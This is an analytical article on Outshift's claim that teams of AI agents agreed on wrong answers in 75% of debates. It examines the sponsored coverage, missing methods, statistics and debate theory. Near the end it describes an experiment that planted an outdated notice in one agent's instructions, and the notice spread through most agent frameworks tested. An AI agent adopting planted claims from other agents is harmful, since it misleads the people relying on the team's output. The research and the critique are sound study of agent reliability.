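# Outshift's finding that AI agent teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates

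## What Outshift reported and where it was published

In November 2026 Outshift, the incubation arm of the networking company Cisco, reported on debates it had staged among teams of five AI agents. In 75% of the debates, every agent ended up agreeing on the wrong outcome, according to VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026). Teams that gave in early also did less work, so these failures would have looked efficient in a cost report.

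### Agents, tokens and traces

An agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) set up to pursue a task over several steps, often with a role and with tools such as a database. An agent team, also called a multi-agent system, is several agents that work on one task and exchange messages. In *MAS-Lab*, Augé, Grassi and colleagues (2026) describe a small team they built at Cisco to plan trips through a fictional network of cities. A moderator agent takes the traveller's request and passes parts of it to three specialists. One looks up timetables and attractions, another works out routes, and the third adds up fares and tracks the budget. A question about the next train needs only one specialist, while a full itinerary needs all three.

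These agents do everything through text, which model providers measure and bill in tokens. A token is about a word or part of one. Each agent has to read the other agents' messages as well as write its own, so a team that exchanges many messages is expensive to run.

A trace is the stored record of what each agent in a session said and did. In the trip planner, the software logs an event whenever an agent calls the language model, uses a tool or hands over work, and shared identifiers link different agents' events into one record. If a human operator refuses to let the route agent query its database, the trace includes the request, the pause and the refusal, so a later reader can tell that the query was blocked and didn't fail on its own. Outshift's evidence includes recorded sessions of this kind, but the 75% figure comes from debates that it set up deliberately.

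### How a debate among agents runs

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds. The debate is meant to help one agent catch another's mistake.

Take an invented question. An empty tank holds 600 litres. A pump adds 40 litres a minute and a leak loses 10. How many minutes does the tank take to fill? It gains 30 litres a minute, so the right answer is 20. An agent that overlooks the leak divides 600 by 40 and gets 15. Five agents might go through two rounds of debate like this:

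| Agent | Answer when working alone | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| E | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Two of the five agents, A and B, start with the right answer. In round 1, every agent reads all five answers with their working. B sees that three other agents did the same calculation and switches to their answer, 15. In round 2, A is the only one left with the right answer, and it switches too. The team has reached a false consensus, in which every member agrees on a wrong answer. A and B show conformity, an agent's tendency to move towards the others' answer because they hold it. Neither learned anything new about the tank, because the leak was in the question from the start. The same procedure could have ended with five right answers if A's working had persuaded the others. The two outcomes look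 alike from inside the session, so only someone who has worked out the answer separately can tell them apart.

Designers also have to choose how a debate produces its final answer. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) covers 97 debate methods with a defined way of doing this. In about a fifth of them, the agents debate until they all agree, and in 13% a judge weighs the arguments. Others take a majority vote, average the numbers or give more weight to confident agents. The choice can change the result. A majority vote among the five agents above gives 15 at every stage, but a judge who checked the arithmetic before round 2 could still have picked A's answer.

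Many debates also stop as soon as everyone agrees, which saves the tokens that further rounds would use. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) tested this stopping rule on a set of engineering questions. Debates that ended at the first unanimous answer took 1.8 rounds on average, and 17.4% of their final answers were wrong, with no mechanism to flag which ones. A failed debate can therefore use few tokens. If A had given in one round earlier, for example, round 2 would not have run. VentureBeat's account does not mention which stopping rule Outshift used.

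### Outshift and its stake in the result

Outshift is made up of start-up-like teams inside Cisco that work on AI agents, infrastructure and quantum networking. Its head, Vijoy Pandey, is a senior vice president at Cisco who has a doctorate in computer science and previously held leadership positions at Google and IBM. He also oversees Cisco Research and co-chairs the company's Responsible AI committee, according to his biography on *Connection Is Not Cognition*, SuperDataScience's web page for a podcast episode with Pandey as the guest.

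Most of what Outshift has released in this area is free. Its open-source project AGNTCY, now part of the Linux Foundation, lets agents find one another, manages their identities and access rights, and carries their messages. Pandey said in Fierce Network's *Cisco is building an "Internet of Cognition"* that this covers only the form of what agents send each other, and that nothing yet deals with what the messages mean. Outshift calls the missing part the Internet of Cognition, and wants to add software that lets agents share their intent and reasoning as well as data. In November 2026 it announced four open-source tools for this, covering agreement on goals, negotiation, failure detection and testing. PyPI, the public library of Python software, lists an open-source package from the same project, *IoC CFN Cognitive Agents*, with one agent that extracts knowledge from traces and another that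 handles negotiation between several parties.

The commercial interest is therefore indirect. A networking company stands to gain if businesses connect their agents through protocols it designed. Outshift also runs agent teams in production for healthcare, video surveillance and platform engineering, which is the upkeep of the shared systems that software developers build on. LangChain's *How Outshift by Cisco achieved a 10x productivity boost* gives a glowing account of the platform engineering system and recommends LangChain's own monitoring product.

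Outshift proposed its remedy before it had the debate result. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025), which The Next Platform's *With Cisco Outshift, Agentic AI Is Teed Up For the Internet Of Cognition* identifies as Cisco's, proposed a layer of network software in which agents would settle on shared meanings before starting a task. In January 2026, Outshift by Cisco (2026) made the wider case in a white paper, *Scaling Out Superintelligence*. The research that produced the 75% figure had been running for eight to nine months when VentureBeat described it in early November, so it began around February or March 2026. Companies usually study the problem they hope to solve, and doing so isn't improper, but a written account of the method is especially important here because the people who ran the debates already had a solution to offer.

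### From podcast to custom content

Outshift had been making the argument in sponsored content for some time. It sponsored Emerj's *From Connected Agents to Collective Intelligence*, an interview in which its head of engineering, Guillaume De Saint Marc, says that agents fail because they interpret the same instruction differently. The interview cites failure rates from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Axios' *AI's next leap*, another sponsored article, quotes Pandey on the need for a common language among agents. In July 2026 MIT Technology Review Insights, the custom content arm of MIT Technology Review, ran a piece that Brothers Judd Blog's *…AND CHEAPER…* (2026) excerpts. The piece describes four hypothetical healthcare agents, each expert in its own field, that can exchange data but cannot coordinate a patient's care without a human making the decisions. It quotes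 Pandey as saying that they lack the "connective tissue" to become one team.

The SuperDataScience episode came out on 3 November. According to its summary, Pandey's team analysed sessions from Outshift's own deployments and from public traces, and found a cognitive failure "in every single one". Cognitive failure is Outshift's term for agents failing to align on a goal, coordinate their work, negotiate trade-offs or check the result. The summary does not mention the staged debates. Pandey recorded the interview before the new tools shipped, and one of them was renamed between the recording and the release.

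The 75% figure appeared the next day in VentureBeat, under the byline "VB Staff" and the label "Presented by Outshift". The article draws on a conversation between Pandey and VentureBeat's chief executive, Matt Marshall, at a VentureBeat event. Pandey argued that companies cannot fix their agent teams with shared context alone (memory, documents and operating procedures that every agent can consult). He said the teams also need coordination, meaning ways to agree on the goal, divide and negotiate the work, and check the joint result.

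On 1 December MIT Technology Review Insights published "Building the next cognitive network", which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised the same day. The 75% figure appeared there again, alongside results from an experiment with ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The finding that every session contained a failure also reappeared, but it was now about the ChatDev sessions, whereas in the podcast summary it was about Outshift's deployments and public traces. The two sets of sessions may overlap or be separate.

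Neither the VentureBeat article nor the December piece in MIT Technology Review is independent reporting, and both are best read as Outshift's own account of its work. The VentureBeat article is marked "Presented by Outshift", meaning that the company behind the finding also backed the article, and it quotes only Pandey on the result. MIT Technology Review noted that its editorial staff did not produce the December piece. Sponsorship does not make the 75% figure wrong, but it does affect who has checked it. A reporter with no tie to Outshift could have asked how the debates ran and who decided which outcomes were wrong, and an academic referee would have insisted on knowing.

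On the podcast's page, the link to Outshift's website carries a marketing tag, which is a reason for some caution about the episode but does not show that Outshift paid for it. The tag includes the words "paid-media" and "podcast", the sort of label that advertisers use to count visitors from placements they have bought. It also refers to AGNTCY and the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, so it may be left over from an earlier campaign. This was Pandey's third appearance on the show. The sponsors listed on the page include Dell but not Outshift.

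All three outlets relayed what Pandey and Outshift told them, so their coverage over four weeks does not amount to three independent confirmations. The source of the claim is also easy to miss. VentureBeat's headline presents the 75% as a fact about "AI teams" in general and leaves out Outshift's name. Newsroom America's headline credits the December piece to MIT Technology Review, and the note about custom content appears only at the end of the summary.

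As of early December 2026, Outshift appears not to have published a paper, data or a description of its method for the debates. VentureBeat directs readers to Outshift's public code repositories, but only for the four tools. Without a write-up, nobody outside the company can rerun the debates or check how Outshift scored them.

Cisco's engineers do publish experiments in that kind of detail. In a June 2026 paper on one of the four tools, Augé and colleagues compared five ways of organising their trip-planning team on 100 test requests each. They named the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, explained how they scored the answers, and released the requests and the analysis with the software. They cautioned that their results are a test of the software and do not establish which design is best in general. Their experiments cover reasoning methods, team structures, safety controls and memory, but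 not debates.

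## What the 75% figure and the other Outshift numbers can show

### The debates

Little is public about how the debates behind the 75% figure ran. According to VentureBeat, the agents gave up their own positions on the way to agreement, so they presumably disagreed at the start. But they could all have started with different wrong answers and settled on one of them.

If 75% of all the debates ended in agreement on a wrong outcome, at most 25% ended right, and unanimous teams were wrong at least three-quarters of the time. Published debates have gone much better. On the 485 engineering questions in *From Debate to Decision*, the agents were unanimous and right on 375 after three rounds, and unanimous and wrong on 83. Random guessing on a test with four options per question would score about 25%. Outshift therefore probably used very hard questions, or set up the debates so that mistakes were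 likely, for example by giving the agents conflicting goals. Either would be a legitimate way to study failure, but a company couldn't then use 75% to estimate how often its own agents go wrong.

Outshift has not said:

- how many debates it ran, and on how many different questions
- what the questions were, and whether each had one right answer
- who or what judged an outcome to be wrong
- which language models the agents used, and whether all five used the same one
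- how many rounds the agents had, and what ended a debate
- how often one agent working alone got the same questions right
- how teams did under any other arrangement, such as a vote without discussion

It is also unclear which debates the 75% counts, and that choice can change the rate. In *From Debate to Decision*, the agents initially disagreed on 312 of the engineering questions, and 75 of those (24%) ended in false consensus. With the 8 questions on which every agent was wrong from the start, the total is 83, or 17% of all 485 questions. If Outshift counted only debates that began with a disagreement, its overall rate could be higher or lower than 75%.

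### How anyone could tell that an outcome was wrong

VentureBeat's headline refers to a wrong "answer" and the article itself to a wrong "outcome". Anyone can check the answer to an arithmetic question, but the article's main example is a sales deal, with one agent each for sales, engineering, product, finance and legal. The debate teams also had five agents. If Outshift staged debates of this kind, somebody had to decide which terms would have been best for the company, and another judge might have decided differently.

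Researchers can deal with this by measuring agreement and correctness separately. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes debates among three agents running on different models, with two rounds of revision. For opinion survey questions, which have no right answer, it reports only how often agents who had disagreed ended up unanimous. For questions with a right answer, it also reports how often the majority was right and how often a consensus was correct. A similarly short description of Outshift's debates would answer several of the questions above.

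### What the debates need for comparison

Long debates normally end in unanimity. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of agents that disagreed at the start. By round 12, 94–99% of the groups that debated were unanimous, compared with about 36% of those in a comparison condition called reflection. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that debate removed almost all disagreement within one round, and that by round 3 every wrong decision was unanimous.

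If Outshift's teams behaved in the same way, they would have ended up unanimous almost regardless of the answers they started with. "75% were unanimous and wrong" would then mean little more than "75% were wrong", and the unanimity would be weak evidence that agents gave in to one another. If a single agent working alone also gets about three-quarters of the questions wrong, the debate probably didn't cause the teams' errors.

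The agents' first answers would help settle this. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, many groups of three began with two agents agreeing and the third dissenting. When such a group became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time, depending on the model. Wrong unanimous answers most often came from groups whose original majority was wrong. In those cases, a vote before the debate would have been wrong too, and the debate only removed the dissenting answer. Outshift would need to report how many of its teams began with a majority for the right answer and ended without one.

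A useful comparison group would get the same questions without the full exchange of arguments, like the controls in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*. Those controls suggest that most of the lost disagreement came from agents reconsidering the question and conforming to the answers they were shown, and that reading the others' full arguments added only a little. Without similar controls, nobody can tell how much of Outshift's 75% comes from the debating.

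The choice of models also matters because agents can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates two causes of false consensus. Agents may conform to one another, or they may share the same weaknesses because they run on the same model or on models with similar training. The report cites a comparison of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If Outshift ran five copies of one model, some teams may have agreed on the wrong answer before exchanging any messages. Better negotiation would do little for those teams, but switching some agents to a different model might help more.

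### Why the number of debates matters

A rate of 75% could come from four debates or a thousand. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for several possible numbers of debates, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for percentages. The interval is roughly the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

| Debates ending in false consensus | 95% interval for the true rate |
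|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 30.1% to 95.4% |
| 15 of 20 | 53.1% to 88.8% |
| 150 of 200 | 68.6% to 80.5% |
| 750 of 1,000 | 72.2% to 77.6% |

With 20 debates, the true rate might be only a little over half. With 200, it would almost certainly be above two-thirds.

These intervals assume that the debates were independent of one another, which they would not be if Outshift ran the same questions many times. Suppose it ran 200 debates by putting each of 10 questions to 20 teams. A hard question would then produce a whole batch of failures. Statisticians allow for this by working out an effective number of debates:

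effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of debates and m is the number per question. The correlation ρ measures how alike debates on the same question are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than debates on different questions, and 1 if they always end the same way. With ρ at 0.5, the 200 debates count as 200 / 10.5, or about 19, independent debates, and the interval is about as wide as the one for 15 of 20.

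Running more debates would give a more precise failure rate, but only for the kind of question Outshift chose. A thousand debates on trick questions, for example, would not show how often teams fail on other questions.

### A failure in every session

The three accounts of Outshift's other main finding, a cognitive failure in every session, differ on which sessions it covers.

| Account | Sessions | Finding |
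|---|---|---|
| SuperDataScience, 3 November | Outshift's own deployments and public traces | A cognitive failure in every session |
| VentureBeat, 4 November | Sessions from a study of agent teams that included Outshift's deployments | Cognitive failures in every session, "in one category of failure" |
| Newsroom America, 1 December | Coding sessions in ChatDev | At least one case per session of agents misreading each other, verifying nothing and reaching a false consensus |

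VentureBeat's qualifier is hard to interpret. Outshift may have sorted failures into categories and found one of those categories in every session. Or it may have looked only at sessions that had already gone wrong in a particular way, in which case a failure in all of them would be unsurprising.

A collection of 1,642 traces from the Berkeley researchers cited in the sponsored Emerj interview may link the podcast's sessions to the ChatDev ones. The collection includes ChatDev and could be the "public traces" that the podcast summary mentions, but Outshift has not confirmed this.

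Like a percentage, the finding that "every session" contained a failure is stronger evidence when there are more sessions. If only 74% of all sessions contained a failure, a sample of ten would still have a failure in every session about one time in twenty. If 100 out of 100 sessions contained a failure, the same reasoning would put the true rate at 97% or more.

The term "cognitive failure" is broad, and that matters even more than the number. Most long meetings between people would contain at least one such lapse, and many still end in a sensible decision. To judge whether these failures matter, a reader needs to know how often the sessions that contained them went wrong, and the ChatDev figures are directly relevant to that.

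### Accuracy in the ChatDev sessions

In the ChatDev sessions, accuracy was 98% with one failure, 81% with two and 16% with three, according to Newsroom America's summary. The summary does not define accuracy, which could be the share of sessions that produced a working program or an average score across tests of the code.

Outshift's finding that every session contained a cognitive failure is much less alarming than it sounds. On either definition, sessions with one failure were still 98% accurate, so a single failure lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Nobody can check the real difference, because Outshift found no session without a failure to compare with.

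The 98% also shows that "false consensus" means something different here than in the debates, where the team's final outcome was wrong. A ChatDev session could include a false consensus and still end well, so the agents must usually have agreed on something smaller, such as a detail that they later corrected or that didn't affect the program. Combining the two results as evidence of one problem would be a mistake.

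Accuracy falls steeply as the number of failures rises. If each failure independently carried a 2% risk of ruining the session, accuracy would be about 96% with two failures and 94% with three, but the actual figures are far lower. Either failures do more damage in combination, or sessions with several failures differ from the rest in some other way.

Task difficulty is an obvious candidate. Hard tasks give agents more to misunderstand and are more likely to end badly whatever the agents do. If, for illustration, agents succeeded on 99% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and cognitive failures had no effect, the mix of tasks below would produce Outshift's figures.

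| Failures in the session | Share of sessions on easy tasks (invented) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 98% |
| Two | 80% | 81% |
| Three | 7% | 16% |

Difficulty could explain the whole fall only if nearly all the three-failure sessions were on hard tasks and almost none of the one-failure sessions were. It may well explain part of the fall but not all of it.

Another problem with counting failures is that one mistake can appear in several places. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs and found that the median error passed through five recorded steps before it became visible. Commonly, the record of the task contained a mistaken belief, one agent sent it to another, and it led to a wrong action. A second, independent fault contributed to the failure in only 26 of the runs. Someone reviewing such a run could count a misunderstanding,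 a lack of coordination and a missing check as three failures, even though all three came from one mistake. A serious mistake would spread further, so it would raise the count as well as ruin the result. The count could also rise if the reviewers knew which sessions had gone wrong and searched those more thoroughly. Outshift has not said who counted the failures or whether they knew the results.

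Introducing failures on purpose could show whether they cause bad results or only coincide with them. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) did this with four parts of an agent system. The researchers compared each run with a broken part to two controls, one left unchanged and one in which they restored the part. When they broke the part called admission, 43 of 72 runs still reached the right answer. When they broke any of the other three parts, none of 72 runs did. The researchers expected this, since those breaks left the system no route to the right answer. A simple count of failures therefore mixes fatal ones with ones that often do no harm. Outshift could run the same kind of test in ChatDev by adding one misunderstanding to a session, leaving an identical session alone, and comparing the resulting programs.

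### Whether the debates and the coding sessions are separate

Outshift's public statements do not make clear whether the 75% figure comes from ChatDev. VentureBeat's account of the debates does not mention ChatDev. Newsroom America's summary gives the ChatDev accuracy figures and the 75% in one sentence, which makes them look like results from one experiment.

The debates and the ChatDev sessions were more likely separate experiments. In ChatDev's original design, agents with roles such as programmer and tester mostly talk in pairs, unlike in a debate among five. The numbers also fit a single experiment poorly. If the debates were the ChatDev sessions, at most 25% of those sessions could have ended with the right answer. Since sessions with one or two failures were at least 81% accurate, at least 86% of all sessions would need to have had three failures, assuming that none had more. That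 is possible, but Outshift would then have based its two better accuracy figures on at most 14% of the sessions.

### The reading most favourable to Outshift

The 75% figure would be alarming if Outshift ran several hundred debates on many different questions, each with a clear right answer that a single agent usually found. Discussion would then have led agents that were usually right on their own to agree on a wrong answer most of the time. Nothing Outshift has published contradicts this reading, and other researchers have seen the same kind of failure at a lower rate. *From Debate to Decision* reports that agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions across all subjects, and that 469 of those debates (23.9%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer by round 3. Five agents with competing goals could plausibly do worse than agents answering test questions.

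The ChatDev figures can also be read as supporting Outshift. A team may recover from one misunderstanding because a later step exposes it, but after three it may have too little sound work left to recover. If so, catching failures early would prevent most of the damage. The fall from 81% to 16% is also unlikely to be due to chance. If accuracy means the share of sessions that ended correctly, a rounded figure of 81% requires at least 16 sessions, and 16% requires at least 19. Even with groups that small, the 95% confidence intervals would be 57% to 93% and 6% to 38%, which do not overlap.

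The count of failures is useful even without proof that they caused the bad results. If hard tasks explain both, a company that finds three such failures in a trace still has good reason to check the program before using it.

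## Theory: when agreement among agents is a sign of a right answer

Agreement among agents is good evidence that their answer is right when each agent reached it separately and is right more often than not. The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved the basic result in 1785. Under these conditions, a vote among several agents can be more accurate than one agent. If either condition fails, the team's agreement may not be good evidence.

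### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a group that chooses between a right answer and a wrong one by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two assumptions. The voters must be independent, so that knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help predict whether the others are. They must also be competent, meaning that each has the same probability of being right and that this probability is above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

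Take five independent agents with a solo accuracy of 70%. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

P(k right) = C(5, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(5 − k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of five. The majority is right if at least three agents are:

- three right: 10 × 0.343 × 0.09 = 30.9%
- four right: 5 × 0.2401 × 0.3 = 36.0%
- five right: 0.16807 = 16.8%

That adds up to 83.7%, well above the 70% of one agent. All five are right 0.7^5 = 16.8% of the time and all wrong only 0.3^5 = 0.24% of the time, or about once in 400 questions. When such a team is unanimous, it is therefore right 98.6% of the time (16.8 out of 17.05).

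If agents are wrong more often than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single agent. When each of five agents is right 30% of the time, the majority is right only 16.3% of the time.

Jurors who never speak to each other may still not be independent, because they can all believe the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that shared evidence, concepts and methods link people's votes in the same way. A trick question might similarly mislead a whole team of agents. Suppose each of five agents is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, which are trick questions. Each agent's overall accuracy is still 70%, but the majority is now right only 74.6% of the time. All five are wrong on 14.8% of questions, about 60 times as often as if their errors were independent, and a unanimous answer is right just 75%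 of the time.

### What solo accuracy would produce a 75% failure rate

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to estimate the agents' solo accuracy from Outshift's figure. With two possible answers, the solo accuracy at which 75% of teams would unanimously choose the wrong one depends on how the agents influence or resemble one another.

If the agents are independent and never change their answers, a team can agree on a wrong answer only when all five agents are wrong by themselves. If each agent is right with probability p, this happens in 75% of debates when (1 − p)^5 = 0.75, so 1 − p = 0.944 and p is about 6%.

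If the agents are copies that always give the same answer, the team is wrong as often as a single agent is. Then 1 − p = 0.75, so each agent's probability of being right, p, is 25%.

If the agents start out independent but all adopt the initial majority's answer, that majority must be right in only 25% of debates:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.25

Trying values of p gives about 36%.

| How the five agents behave | Unanimous and wrong at 70% solo accuracy | Chance that a unanimous answer is right at 70% solo accuracy | Solo accuracy that gives 75% unanimous and wrong |
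|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no discussion | 0.24% | 98.6% | about 6% |
| Copies that always err together | 30% | 70% | 25% |
| All adopt the initial majority's answer | 16.3% | 83.7% | about 36% |

All three solo accuracies are below 50%, so on any of these accounts the questions were very hard or misleading. The other possibility is that debate led agents away from the right answer. Independent agents with 70% solo accuracy would start with a right majority in 83.7% of debates. Even if every team that started with a wrong majority agreed on the wrong answer, about 70% of the teams that started with a right majority would also have to do so to reach 75% false consensus.

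The 75% figure alone cannot separate hard questions from harmful debate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, show how far the choice of questions can go. They collected questions from six standard tests that a single agent consistently got wrong. A vote among five agents scored 14.0% on them, and an ordinary debate scored 22.1%. The debating teams got about 78% of the questions wrong, close to Outshift's rate, even though debate had improved on the vote. (Liu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, whether or not the team was unanimous.)

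The agents' solo accuracy on Outshift's questions would narrow things down, however many possible answers there were and however similar the agents:

- At 25% or below, the teams could all have been wrong before anyone exchanged a message.
- Above 25%, some agents must have given up a right answer, because all five agents can't start out wrong more often than the average agent does.
- Above 55%, some teams must have started with a right majority and lost it. If at least three of the five agents start out wrong in 75% of debates, at least 45% of all first answers are wrong (0.75 × 3/5).

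### Errors that similar models share

False consensus can come from shared errors as well as from conformity. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That rate is for 71 models on HELM, a public ranking run by Stanford University, where random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. On a larger ranking of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against about 13% for random choice.

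Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A team of strong models from rival companies may therefore be less varied than it looks.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some, the models' answers were about as scattered as random guesses, while on others every model chose the same wrong answer.

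When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

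The remaining dissenters can then conform, as they did in the tank example. Each agent may treat the others' answers as separate evidence even when they all come from one shared weakness. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents abandon right answers.

### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, built a mathematical model of debate to ask whether discussion raises accuracy on average. An agent in their model puts a weight on each possible answer. With a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, it answers correctly 70% of the time. In every round it reads all the answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it:

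new belief in the right answer = (old weight on it + number of agents that gave it) / (old total weight + number of agents)

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on wrong answers, which is a 70% belief in the right answer. Each agent then adds 1 to the matching weight for each of the five answers given. If all five answers are right, each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 12/15, or 80%. If only two are right, it falls to 9/15, or 60%. On average 3.5 of the five are right, so the average new belief is 10.5/15, which is still 70%.

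The agents' belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round of debate equals its value now, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A single debate may raise or lower that belief, but debate does not raise it on average.

Debating until everyone agrees can therefore be less accurate than voting before the debate. If average accuracy stays at 70% and every team ends up unanimous, 70% of teams are right and 30% are wrong. A vote among the same agents before the debate would have been right 83.7% of the time if they were independent. The model doesn't imply that agents will become unanimous, but the arithmetic applies whenever they do and average accuracy is unchanged. Such debates would match Outshift's finding of agreement on the wrong answer 75% of the time only if agents working alone were right 25% of the time.

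A second theorem in the paper extends Condorcet's result to questions with more than two answers. If each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any other answer, a large enough group will almost always select it, even if each voter's chance of choosing it is below one half.

Choi and colleagues also compared voting with debate on seven tests, using five agents and two small open models. These are the average scores:

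| Model | One agent | Vote among five | Three rounds of debate, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 67.9% |

For Qwen, all of the gain came from voting, and debate then erased it. For Llama, debate kept a little over half of the gain from voting. Three agents running on the larger GPT-4 model scored within two percentage points of a plain vote on four tests, whether they debated or not. All of these models are old, so the gaps may be different sizes for current ones.

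Individual agents' accuracy mostly stayed flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But among Qwen agents, accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% in the first recorded round to 40.5% in the fifth, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 77.4% to 72.9%. The theorem doesn't explain these falls, which suggest that debate sometimes makes agents less accurate.

The theorem assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds if the agents are identical and all read one another, but it can fail if they are arranged in a line or ring and read only their neighbours. It can also fail if the agents start with different beliefs, although the team's combined belief still stays constant if they all read one another and start with the same total weight.

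A more serious simplification is that agents only count answers and ignore the reasoning behind them. In the example of the leaking tank, they would give agent A's correct working no more weight than the calculation that left out the leak. The theorem describes a debate in which nothing favours the right answer, so it doesn't rule out that good arguments could help agents reach it.

### Attempts to favour the right answer

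Choi and colleagues tested how much scores would improve if any agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. With three rounds, Qwen's average score rose from 71.1% to 82.4%. The method requires knowing the answer in advance, so researchers have looked for signals that might be used instead.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate can amplify correct answers and beat a vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that this proof needs at least one agent to start with an answer that fits the truth better than any alternative. They see no contradiction with Choi and colleagues, because the two theorems cover different conditions. But the tank team began with two right answers and still failed, so a right answer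 at the start isn't always enough in practice.

In Yoa and colleagues' own design, one agent leads and can consult others only when it is unsure, so a leader that is confident but wrong consults nobody. The design used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. The guaranteed improvement depends on the consulted agents often being right and on the leader learning from them when they are.

Confidence could also help the agents decide whom to follow. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that belief drifts towards the truth if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers first trained theirs to report confidence accurately. They also chose a varied set of first answers, which raised the share of questions where at least one of five Qwen agents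 began with the right answer from 79% to 91%. Together, these changes beat a plain vote on every reported test, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) similarly trains agents to judge each other's arguments better, but its proof of improvement assumes that the training works.

Liu and colleagues give more influence to agents that correctly predict what the others will say. An agent that recognizes a tempting wrong answer may also predict that the others will choose it, while those others expect everyone to agree with them. On their hard questions, GPT-4o-mini averaged 43% with this method, compared with 29% with ordinary debate. However, they set up a minority of agents to be more critical, and their proof assumes that the agent with the right answer can predict the majority's mistake. An agent with a different wrong answer might predict that mistake just as well.

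All of these methods work with the information the agents already have. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) instead gives agents different information, and cites a proof by Shin that a closed discussion can only lose information about the truth. An agent in a closed discussion can still improve its answer by using information it had overlooked, as when it rereads the question about the tank and notices the leak.

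Each method relies on a signal that correlates with being correct. If wrong agents are more confident or more persuasive than correct ones, the same mechanism will push a team towards agreeing on a wrong answer.

### How one false claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines false consensus and models how it develops. It follows a single false claim, such as the wrong version of a software library. An agent counts as adopting the claim if its output states or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

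In their notation, s_i(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t, and S(t) is the average of s_i(t) across the team. The team has reached false consensus when S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds.

This is looser than every agent agreeing on a wrong final answer, and probably closer to what "false consensus" means in the ChatDev sessions. An S(t) of 75% could mean that three-quarters of the agents adopt the claim in every session, or that all of them do in three-quarters of sessions.

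The probability changes from round to round as follows:

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × s_j(t))]

Here β is the chance that an agent picks up the claim from another agent that holds it, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it. The product ∏, taken over every agent j whose messages agent i reads, is the chance that none of them passes the claim to agent i.

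For teams whose agents talk to one another directly, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. If one of five agents starts with the false claim and all five read one another, S(t) rises from 20% to 49% after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three.

A claim held by few agents tends to spread when β × ρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. In a team of five who all read one another, ρ(A) is 4, so the early growth stops only if β is below a quarter of δ. Xie and colleagues also tested a message filter designed to lower β and raise δ.

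To test whether real systems behave this way, they planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and ran six popular agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. In two frameworks where a supervisor directs the other agents, a false claim planted with the supervisor reached 100% of the team, but one planted with an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16%.

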